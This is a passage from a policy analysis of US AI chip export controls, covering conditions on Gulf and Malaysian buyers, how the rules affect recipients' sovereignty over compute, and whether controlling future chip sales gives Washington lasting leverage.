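Supporters of wide exports disagree about whether buyers should have to give anything besides money for the chips. Sacks's public remarks and Huang's lobbying favour fewer restrictions, but the Commerce Department has often asked buyers for more than payment. Just Security cites reports that the department authorised Emirati sales only after pressing the Emirates to act on their investment pledges. A demand for investment is also a condition, and it can delay a shipment just as a security check can. Some of the delay that frustrates supporters of wide exports may therefore have come from officials on their own side.

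The link between chips and investment is often vague. In its announcement on Qatar, the Commerce Department says the chip deal follows an economic partnership agreed in May 2025. The department values the partnership at $1.2 trillion or more, some of it direct US investment, but does not make the chips conditional on that money. Qatar's commerce ministry said the agreement would encourage "reciprocal investments" between private institutions, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, which found no disclosed financial commitments.

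The Qatar deal also has security terms. According to the official summary, these include rules on physical and remote access and a duty to check who the customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. So even a deal that the department promotes as a way to increase exports comes with some conditions.

The clearest case of the US charging for permission to export chips concerned China itself. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD could get licences to sell certain chips there if they paid the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chavez calls this a "pay-to-export" model and warns that it could weaken US strategic leverage. The payment raises money from each sale but does not limit how the buyer uses the chips.

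Soliman accepts security conditions but wants the same published standards for all trusted partners instead of terms bargained case by case. Other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could then join through a "plug-and-play" framework, knowing the terms before they applied.

### Whether the Emirates got too good a deal

Just Security objects mainly that the administration gave up control over compute in the July 2026 UAE rule and got very little in return. The Emirates appeared to make no new security commitments and no concessions on their relations with China or Russia. G42 could now import chips without the security conditions placed on its earlier shipments, including limits on remote use by Chinese companies. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment.

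In reply, the administration first points to the military help that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited in the rule. The BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also credits the Emirates with a commitment to preventing diversion and says they "reaffirmed" their 2025 investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In the rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS said that it keeps an export control officer in the Emirates and works with local authorities against smuggling networks. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' digest, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), stresses that the rule excludes advanced computing from the wider easing, which some press coverage missed.

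These points show that BIS kept some control. They are weaker evidence of what the United States gained, because the Emirates had promised the investments and given the military help before BIS issued the rule. The November 2026 rule has since addressed part of the objection by applying its limit on compute for Chinese companies to data centres in the Emirates as well.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Majority American ownership would give US authorities more oversight of G42, but the July rule does not require it.

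If G42 already depends on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud, Washington may be able to influence it without licensing each shipment. The press release and the rule also omit this argument, though it fits this camp's theory best.

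## How the conditions affect recipients' control over their own compute

Supporters of strict conditions and supporters of wide sales both expect recipients to keep depending on American chips. Many of the governments buying the chips hope to end that dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that most G20 members now have a budget line for "sovereign AI". The two University of Surrey researchers find the idea elastic, since claims of digital sovereignty have ranged from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. They therefore ask which capabilities a state actually controls, and at which layer of the technology.

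### Five questions about a data centre

For a building full of AI chips, sovereignty over compute comes down to five questions:

- **Location:** whose territory do the chips stand on? The host state can tax the site, inspect it, cut off its electricity or, in an extreme case, seize it.
- **Ownership:** who owns the chips? The owner can sell them, borrow against them and keep the income.
- **Operation:** who runs them? The operator holds the administrator passwords and decides whose work goes first.
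- **Use:** who decides which customers and purposes to allow?
- **Replacement:** who decides whether newer chips may take their place?

A state can have full authority over the data centres on its territory but no say in whether their chips can be replaced. Malaysia's parliament can regulate every data centre in the country, its police can enter one with a warrant, and its government can keep chips out of the country. But if the Malaysian company that owns a data centre wants newer Nvidia chips, officials at BIS in Washington decide whether it gets them.

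The table applies the five questions to chips that each recipient acquires for itself, under the US rules of early December 2026.

| Recipient | Location | Owner | Operator | Who decides use? | Who decides replacement? | Source for the US terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | UAE | The agency | The agency | The agency, within US end-use rules | The agency, as long as BIS keeps the current rule | Legal text: Federal Register |
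| G42 | UAE | G42 | G42, or a US cloud company at some sites | G42, within US end-use rules | G42 until 6 April 2027, then BIS unless it extends the approval | Legal text: Federal Register |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Humain, within US end-use rules and unpublished licence conditions | BIS, order by order | Official summary: US Commerce Department |
| Malaysian-owned data centre | Malaysia | The Malaysian company | The Malaysian company | The company, within US end-use rules | BIS, order by order | Law-firm digest: National Law Review |
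| US-owned data centre | Malaysia | The US company | The US company | The company, within US end-use rules | The US company, if its supplier reports to BIS | Law-firm digest: National Law Review |

The host state controls location in every row. Only the Emirati agencies come close to controlling all five, and they can reorder chips freely only because of a rule that BIS can rewrite on its own.

American limits on use apply to all five recipients, including the US-owned data centre. Providing Chinese companies with compute above the threshold requires US permission. This includes access used to train or supply AI models for those companies, according to a law-firm digest, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A government trying to attract Chinese AI developers could therefore not promise them much American compute,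 even in a data centre owned by its own citizens.

The United States also influences how host states use their powers over location. On 24 November 2026 it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related entities on the Entity List over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed has denied evading export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The US listing restricts what exporters may supply to these entities, and the Malaysian instruction also denied them data centre space.

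Malaysia has its own reasons to stop smuggling, but doing nothing would also be risky. According to another press report, Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), if a country tolerates evasion of the November rule, the United States could restrict imports from it, put new barriers on other kinds of chips, or move it to a less favoured position in the US export control system.

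Malaysia has begun to use American categories in its own rules. In July 2025 it started to require permits for high-performance AI chips of US origin entering or leaving the country, according to Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. It now plans to make data centres declare their AI chips, but only those under US export controls, the trade minister told a newspaper, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). If Malaysia passes the rules in that form, BIS could widen or narrow the Malaysian declaration requirement by changing which chips the US controls. The declarations would still give the Malaysian government new information, because the ministry does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers.

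### Why foreign owners have an easier time

Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company with a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, has to wait for a licence before it adds new chips. An American company with a data centre next door does not, even if both sites have the same guards and the same mix of customers. The exclusion was meant to spare American companies paperwork, but it also gives them an advantage over local owners.

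ABES, a Brazilian association of about 2,000 software and technology firms, immediately warned of unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones, according to a press report in Exame, *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the impact.

The difference has a security reason, which is that US authorities can question and prosecute an American parent company far more easily than a Malaysian one. But nationality is a rough guide to risk. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers needs a licence, while an American operator nearby can get chips without one and rent them to Chinese companies up to the threshold.

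The market may already be adjusting. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expects demand for data centres to stay strong but to favour American customers and operators without links to China. Kenanga expects little harm to the construction companies it follows, because they build mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

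A Malaysian owner might avoid the licence by finding an American tenant. National Law Review summarises the exclusion as applying if the "ultimate consignee or end user" has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The Malaysian company would keep the land and the building, but the tenant would choose the chips.

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in early 2025, Barath Harithas noted that data centre developers borrow heavily and expect customers to move in soon after construction. If the chips arrive late, the loan payments still come due, so many owners with empty racks would lease them to an American cloud company that could fill them straight away. Harithas was writing about the AI Diffusion Rule, but the November 2026 rule puts similar pressure on a Malaysian owner waiting for a licence.

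Malaysia's construction boom could therefore continue even if its companies no longer own, operate or replace the hardware. Its investment figures would not show the change, because they count American-owned and Malaysian-owned data centres in the same way.

### G42 may have to change nationality

G42 must likewise either become a US company by April 2027 or apply again to keep its licence-free access.

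If that means majority American ownership, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, G42 would give up majority domestic ownership in return for being able to keep upgrading its chips without a licence. Its row in the table would then look much like that of the US-owned data centre in Malaysia, even though Abu Dhabi runs most of its AI ventures through G42.

The loss would be smaller if BIS accepted a change of legal domicile, because G42 could then keep its present shareholders. The rule does not force G42 to change nationality, but the company might have to go back to ordinary licences if it stayed Emirati.

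The rule also lets Emirati government agencies buy chips directly, with no end date and no change of ownership. They could use these chips to build a government cloud, but not one that also served unlisted companies such as Emirati banks.

### The critics' case

Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule often said that few countries outside the allied group could have built leading AI anyway. In a CSIS paper, Harithas responds that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it would never have succeeded. Because the rule's caps were fixed, they would have allowed fewer chips as chips got faster, reminding governments that Washington meant to keep them a generation behind.

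Harithas expected these governments to comply in public but resent it in private, like "reluctant vassals" looking for a way out. Harithas thought a group of them might take a "Third Way" and jointly develop mid-range chips, models and software that would not match the best American technology but would be good enough for most purposes and outside US control. Most forecasters instead expected them to move closer to Washington or drift towards China.

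These predictions have had mixed results. Harithas thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the Diffusion Rule, but it dropped the rule within months. However, the paper named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil among the countries with most to lose, and BIS put all four on its new licensing list in November 2026. There is less evidence so far for the Third Way. One obstacle is that the countries would need somewhere to make their chips. According to National Law Review, the November rule generally requires foundries to treat certain advanced chips as controlled AI chips if the designer is in one of the five newly listed countries or a restricted country group, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. A Malaysian or Saudi start-up that designed its own AI chip could therefore face US export rules when having it made in Taiwan.

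Woodward and Rogoyski base their warning on events that began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. For almost three weeks, businesses and government offices in allied countries had no access to it and usually no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

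That order concerned models rather than chips, but it shows a gap in the five questions. Even if a state controlled everything they cover for a data centre, the American model its ministries use there could suddenly stop working.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could not fully trust American assurances. Russia revived its own system, and China built one. The comparison helps explain why friendly states want an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that they can build one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent AI at the leading edge.

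Powers (2026) makes a harsher criticism of what the Gulf states get for their money. *Nvidia in the Gulf* places the chip deals in a long history of Gulf monarchies recycling oil income through American banks and companies in the expectation that Washington will protect them, and calls the latest round "AI investment qua protection money". Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres then showed that the payments had not secured the buildings or the wider region. Having chips on their own soil gives the Gulf states a form of control, but it also exposes the hardware to attack.

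Powers's own evidence complicates the picture of subordination, because Humain's plans are those of a company that expects to compete. Humain wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2034 and has a partnership under which it may buy up to 600,000 chips from Nvidia over three years. It is also testing a voice-operated product that it hopes will challenge Windows and macOS. But the 35,000 chips approved for Humain in 2025 are only about 6 per cent of the 600,000, and it needs further American approval to install any of the rest in Saudi Arabia.

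### Why recipients accept the terms

Malaysian ministers have been much calmer than the critics. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters in November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Johari called the chips strategic assets and predicted that the US rules would give investors "clear direction". The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also promised compliance and expected talks with Washington to find common ground, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

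The investment at stake helps to explain this. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit, and the United States was the country's largest foreign investor. The new rule itself looks likely to do little economic damage. In the worst case considered by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction would lower economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points. Losing American chips and investors altogether would presumably do far more damage.

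A minister can also be content with an outcome that hurts a local cloud company, because an American data centre brings construction jobs and electricity sales just as a Malaysian one does. The strongest complaint in Brazil came from an association of companies that compete with the American subsidiaries and don't gain from those jobs and sales.

Antonelli (2026), a director of the Atlantos institute, accepts in the opinion column *Entre Washington e Pequim* that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries, and stresses that Brazil can still buy the chips. But Antonelli objects that the rule makes trade permanently subject to political authorisation, and that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. Choosing a side would be expensive for Brazil, because China has been its main trading partner since 2009 and the United States remains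 an important investor and source of technology.

Gulf states accepted the conditions partly for the status the deals offered. A Saudi-based executive hoped that the 2025 deals would make the region the "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China, according to Just Security. By early summer 2026, however, the promised chips were still delayed, and Emirati leaders were voicing growing frustration with Washington.

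The best argument for accepting the terms is that refusing them usually means fewer chips, and a state can be freer with restricted compute than with none. A country with no AI chips of its own has to rent them abroad, where foreigners decide all five questions. If it accepts American terms, it has chips on its own territory at once and may also own and operate them. Its hospitals can keep patient records under national law, and its universities can adapt models to local languages, without consulting the US government about each project.

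Much of this work doesn't need the newest chips or very many of them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run capable models for its government and critical services on domestically controlled infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Harithas's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so $100 million would buy about 4,000 chips, not counting buildings and power. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends groups of at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, its very large model with public weights. With 4,000 chips, a state could form about 60 such groups.

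Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war with Iran. Humain received some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them. Limits on very large clusters or on Chinese customers may matter little to a government that puts applications first. They matter more to Humain, because it wants to sell compute worldwide.

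The argument weakens as the conditions become more expensive to meet. A state that gives up a cheap Chinese supplier and invests billions in American data centres has to weigh these costs against the freedom it gains. The state also becomes more exposed over time, because a hospital that relies on its own AI servers has more to lose than one that never had any.

### How recipients limit their dependence

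The Paris data centre that MGX is backing, built around the French AI company Mistral, gives Abu Dhabi a stake in compute outside the range of Iranian missiles. France is also in the most favoured country group, so BIS does not normally require a licence to send chips there. But the location is under French control rather than Emirati control. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Europe's large planned AI sites all rely on imported processors, so that dependence remains. The investment spreads the risk but gives the Emirates no say over replacing the processors.

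Humain is also expanding into the United States, where, according to Powers, its joint venture with the American company Global AI is to manage data centres. Humain would not need export licences for chips there, but it would have to accept American jurisdiction over everything else, including court orders and approval of the investment itself. These chips may earn money for Saudi Arabia, but they would not increase its sovereignty over compute at home.

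Buying Chinese chips is a more direct way to escape BIS's control over replacement. The Huawei equipment that G42 gave up under US pressure included chips, according to Powers. A buyer with some Huawei chips could keep essential services running if Washington refused an upgrade, and might get better terms by showing that it had another supplier.

Huawei's chips were slower and scarcer than Nvidia's when Harithas compared them in early 2025. The 910B, by one expert's account Huawei's most advanced AI chip at the time, had between an eighth and a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's best. Huawei may have narrowed the gap since, but customers abroad still have to compete for supply with Chinese companies that cannot freely buy from Nvidia.

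The other drawback is legal. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US export rules, according to a law-firm digest, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS advised companies to confirm with the supplier that all required authorisations were in place. A data centre that ignored this could put its next Nvidia order at risk. If it relied wholly on Huawei, Beijing rather than Washington would have power over its supply of replacement chips, because China has its own export controls.

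Saudi Arabia has accepted American chips without breaking completely with China, keeping Chinese partners in less sensitive parts of the business. Aramco has put models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek into its data centres in Dammam, and Alat, a state-owned manufacturer, has a $2 billion joint venture with China's Lenovo to make servers. Neither arrangement gives the kingdom a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's processors, but both preserve relationships it could build on later.

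Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to copy, offer more protection for less money. A government that stores the weights on its own servers can keep using the model whatever happens to the developer or US policy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing copies instead of relying on a hosted service that could be shut down, and regularly testing the switch to those copies. This would soften the effect of a withdrawal like the one in June 2026. But the models still need chips, and a government with ageing hardware will eventually struggle to run newer, larger models.

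By sharing the cost of a data centre, small countries can use machines they could not afford alone, but they have to agree on who may use them. In 2026 India got a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips, an arrangement Woodward and Rogoyski present as a workable middle path. A regional group that buys Nvidia chips for a shared site in Malaysia still faces the same BIS licensing as a single Malaysian company.

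None of these steps lets a recipient decide for itself when to install newer American chips, which would require a commitment from Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and, as part of export packages, enforceable guarantees of continuity and fallback purchase rights. Countries with something to withhold are best placed to ask for these terms. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which leads the world in the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Malaysia and Brazil have less to bargain with, and a purchase right would require the United States to give up some of its freedom to refuse sales.

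## Whether control of later chips gives lasting leverage

The freedom to refuse sales gives Washington leverage only if going without new chips would hurt a recipient enough to make it offer concessions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which chip-producing countries would refuse advanced AI chips to states that did not meet international AI safeguards. Belfield argues that this penalty would work because chips are hard to stockpile. Older generations go out of date within years or even months, so companies must keep buying, and those that lose access can no longer compete with the leading AI developers.

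US upgrade control relies on the same reasoning, which has four premises:

- New chips are so much better that a fleet of old ones soon counts for little.
- More compute keeps producing better AI models.
- A refused buyer cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.
- The buyer wants to compete with the leading developers.

Belfield admits that the proposal would be much less attractive if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to manage with less.

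### How fast a recipient's share shrinks

Suppose world compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a fraction *f* of a recipient's chips fails. If the recipient gets no new chips, then after *t* years:

share = first share × ((1 − f) / g)^t

With g = 2.5 and f = 5 per cent, the recipient keeps 0.95 / 2.5 = 38 per cent of its first share after one year and 14 per cent after two. A country that started with 1 per cent of world compute would have 0.14 per cent after two years, even though nine-tenths of its chips still worked.

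The value of 2.5 is close to the actual growth rate. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one-year growth in the total computing power of all AI chips sold at 2.6-fold. Their capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold because the latest chips also have more and faster memory.

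A company that wants to train leading models has to keep up with faster-growing rivals. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourfold a year, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table applies the formula to each rate, with f held at 5 per cent. In the rows for the largest data centre, the two companies and model training, the percentages show how much of its relative size a recipient keeps.

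| What the recipient is compared with | Yearly growth (g) | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative value | 2.5 | 38% | 14% |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.6 | 37% | 13% |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 | 29% | 8% |
| Computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 | 24% | 6% |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold to run agents | 4.6 | 21% | 4% |
| Compute for training the most advanced language models | 5 | 19% | 4% |

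The failure rate is the least certain number, because estimates usually give a chip's lifespan instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts that lifespan at "typically only a few years", and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three. If a third of the chips failed each year, the recipient would keep 7 per cent of its initial share of world compute after two years instead of 13. The difference is small because growth elsewhere causes most of the decline in share. But the recipient's own working compute would fall to 44 per cent of its initial level instead of 90. Failures therefore matter most to a ministry that only wants to keep its existing systems running.

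Delay also reduces a recipient's share, by about 40 per cent if it gets no chips for six months at g = 2.6. If the recipient then resumes buying at the world's pace, its share stays at that lower level, so it needs extra chips to catch up. Officials can therefore put real pressure on an ambitious buyer by delaying licences, without refusing any.

Being denied newer chips will probably do less damage in the next generation than it does now. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the estimates on agents, one Nvidia GB300 can do eight times the agent work of an older H200, but the next step, to the Vera Rubin VR200, should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times. G42 and Humain, which already have approval for GB300s, would lose much less per chip by missing the next generation than an operator left with H200s loses now. These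 ratios come from a model of the hardware, and in a test running the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed.

### What the lost compute costs a developer

A fleet of chips can quickly become too small to train leading models, as the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 illustrate. Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s and assuming 40 per cent of peak speed, G42 could do that much computing in about five and a half months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a leading model two years later would need 25 times as much, which would take the same chips more than 11 years.

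Chinese developers have had less compute than their American rivals for years but have stayed fairly close. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that a study by the Institute for Progress found that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI, but that the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. Heffernan (2026) adds in *United States vs China* that the same researchers would expect a gap of about 13 months from compute alone. Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

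A developer with a sixteenth of the compute may therefore be only months behind. This counts against the premise that compute decides the race, but China is an imperfect test because the United States never fully cut it off. ServerNews reports that China has access to compute equal to 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services. The study projects a total of 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent on US-designed chips. China also has far more experienced AI developers than most third countries, so a Gulf company with the same shortage of compute would probably fall further behind.

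Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, uses Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Moonshot would still release models, but the delay would be a severe setback when Chinese developers are only about six months behind US ones. This is a forecast, though, and a company facing new restrictions may have reason to stress the harm.

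### Installed chips do more each year

Few third-country recipients are trying to build the world's best models. Belfield would limit international oversight to five to ten of the largest companies, because leading training runs cost so much. By 2030, one such run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as G42's whole planned campus would use. A government that wants to summarise medical records or answer questions about taxes needs far less, and its existing chips can do such work better every year.

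In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, between fivefold and tenfold a year.

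Owners of old chips do not get the full benefit, because part of the fall comes from newer hardware and competition between AI companies. Suppose better models and software, which also run on old chips, cut the compute needed for a given task by two-thirds each year. A fleet that lost 5 per cent of its chips annually would do 2.85 times as much of today's work after one year and about eight times as much after two, but its share of world compute would fall by nearly nine-tenths over those two years.

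The recipient would still need the better models, but it could download many of them. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Small models have also improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leaders.

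However, Roodman and Bye found that the yearly fall in cost slows to 4.7-fold about two years after a model first reaches a given score. Users may also want more from AI than they do today. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running benchmark tests stayed flat or rose even as given scores became cheaper, partly because developers used larger models. A hospital could use the same chips for years to transcribe appointments, but it would soon need more if its doctors wanted AI agents that spent an hour on each difficult case.

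A company that sells compute is more exposed than the hospital, even if it never trains a model. Customers will compare Humain's prices with those of cloud providers that have newer chips. If a rival's GB300 does several times the work of an older chip, Humain has to charge much less for the older one.

The threat to withhold later chips is therefore strong against a company trying to train leading models and fairly strong against a commercial cloud. It is much weaker against a government with modest needs, at least until its chips start to fail in large numbers. Such a government could also rent newer chips abroad in the meantime.

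### Whether Huawei could supply the chips

One company makes about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, and Taiwan produces 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google's processors are an increasingly serious alternative to Nvidia's, but a buyer that switches to them remains subject to US export controls. To escape those controls, it needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction, which at present mostly means Huawei.

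Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which should equal about 23 million H100s. The 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips, has about half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year use Chinese-made HBM. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions, its output might reach 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI projects for Nvidia in 2028.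 Huawei has since said that its Ascend 960DT will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews, but an earlier launch does not increase Huawei's memory supply.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In one decision, Washington approved GB300s for G42 with the computing power of at least 87,500 H100s, slightly more than the whole Horinger site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* counts about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones there, and notes that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient. A Gulf state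 with cheap electricity could tolerate Huawei's less efficient chips more easily than most buyers, if it could get them.

Much less is known about how many chips Huawei exports than about how many it makes. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office soon withdrew the statement. The plan was also small. If the chips had been 910Cs, which Xataka rates at 76 per cent of an H100, they would have matched fewer than 2,300 H100s. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Huawei's exports today.

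Based on the 2026 production estimates, replacing G42's 35,000 GB300s would take about 150,000 Huawei chips of this year's average power. That is a tenth of Huawei's output, and Chinese customers were also short of the chips. A government that needed the equivalent of 4,000 H100s would need about 6,800 Huawei chips, less than half a per cent of the output. Huawei therefore offers little help to a would-be rival of OpenAI, but it could supply a fair number of governments with ordinary needs.

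The price might suit them too. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At these prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate a model's answers. But Huawei's software is less mature, so buyers would probably get less performance than the specifications imply. They would also risk breaking US export rules, according to BIS's guidance on Ascend chips.

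*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. For now, an extra foreign customer can do little to increase Huawei's output, because memory supply limits production more than demand does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. After that, customers Washington has turned away could do more to help Huawei expand.

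Smuggling also weakens the threat to withhold later chips. In 2024 Belfield thought diversion was relatively small. Since then, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A recipient that was refused chips could hardly build a leading data centre this way, but it might be able to replace chips that fail. If 5 per cent of G42's 35,000 chips failed in a year, it would need 1,750 replacements, and smugglers have moved up to 10,000 chips in one shipment.

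### What recipients could withhold in return

American technology companies need more money, and Gulf investors have it. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. Together with Microsoft, they spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. The Emirates' ten-year pledge of $1.4 trillion comes to $140 billion a year if spread evenly. Even if all of it went to these companies' AI projects, it would cover at most 14 per cent of their likely spending in 2027.

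That is a large sum to lose, but other investors could replace much of it, perhaps on worse terms. The Emirates can only threaten to withhold money they have not yet spent. Once they have paid for a data centre in the United States, it is under American jurisdiction and they cannot take it home. Abu Dhabi therefore has good reason to invest in stages, just as BIS has good reason to release chips in stages.

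Energy gives the Gulf less leverage at present. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined, so American developers do not yet depend on Gulf electricity. They could come to depend on it if building in the United States became much harder and the Gulf sites were safe from attack. Understanding AI notes that many candidates in the November 2026 elections campaigned against data centres and that Democrats won both houses of Congress.

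A host government could also switch off or seize the chips on its territory, but the same arithmetic limits what it would gain by seizing them. If Washington then stopped all deliveries, the seized chips' share of world compute would fall to about 13 per cent of its original level after two years. By then they would be of little use for training leading models, though they could run government services for much longer.

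The host's power to disrupt others would fade as well. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, rising to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The Emirates reportedly negotiated 500,000 chips a year. One year's supply would be 2.5 per cent of the first total but 0.25 per cent of the second. A host therefore has to keep receiving new chips to remain important. An American cloud company with servers in the host country would still suffer from a sudden shutdown, and it might lobby Washington on the host's behalf.

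### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from recipients that had to choose between an expensive concession and their next chips. Malaysian operators with large Chinese customers face such a choice by 17 February 2027. If they give up profitable contracts to protect future purchases, the threat of losing access to later chips works on commercial clouds. If many keep those customers and use old or Chinese chips instead, the threat is weaker than Belfield's argument implies. Operators that drop customers they barely needed would provide little evidence either way.

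G42 faces a similar test when its approval expires on 6 April 2027. A sale of a majority stake to American investors would suggest that it values upgrades highly. But its owners might also sell for the money, so outsiders would need to know what BIS had demanded and what G42 had offered before the sale.

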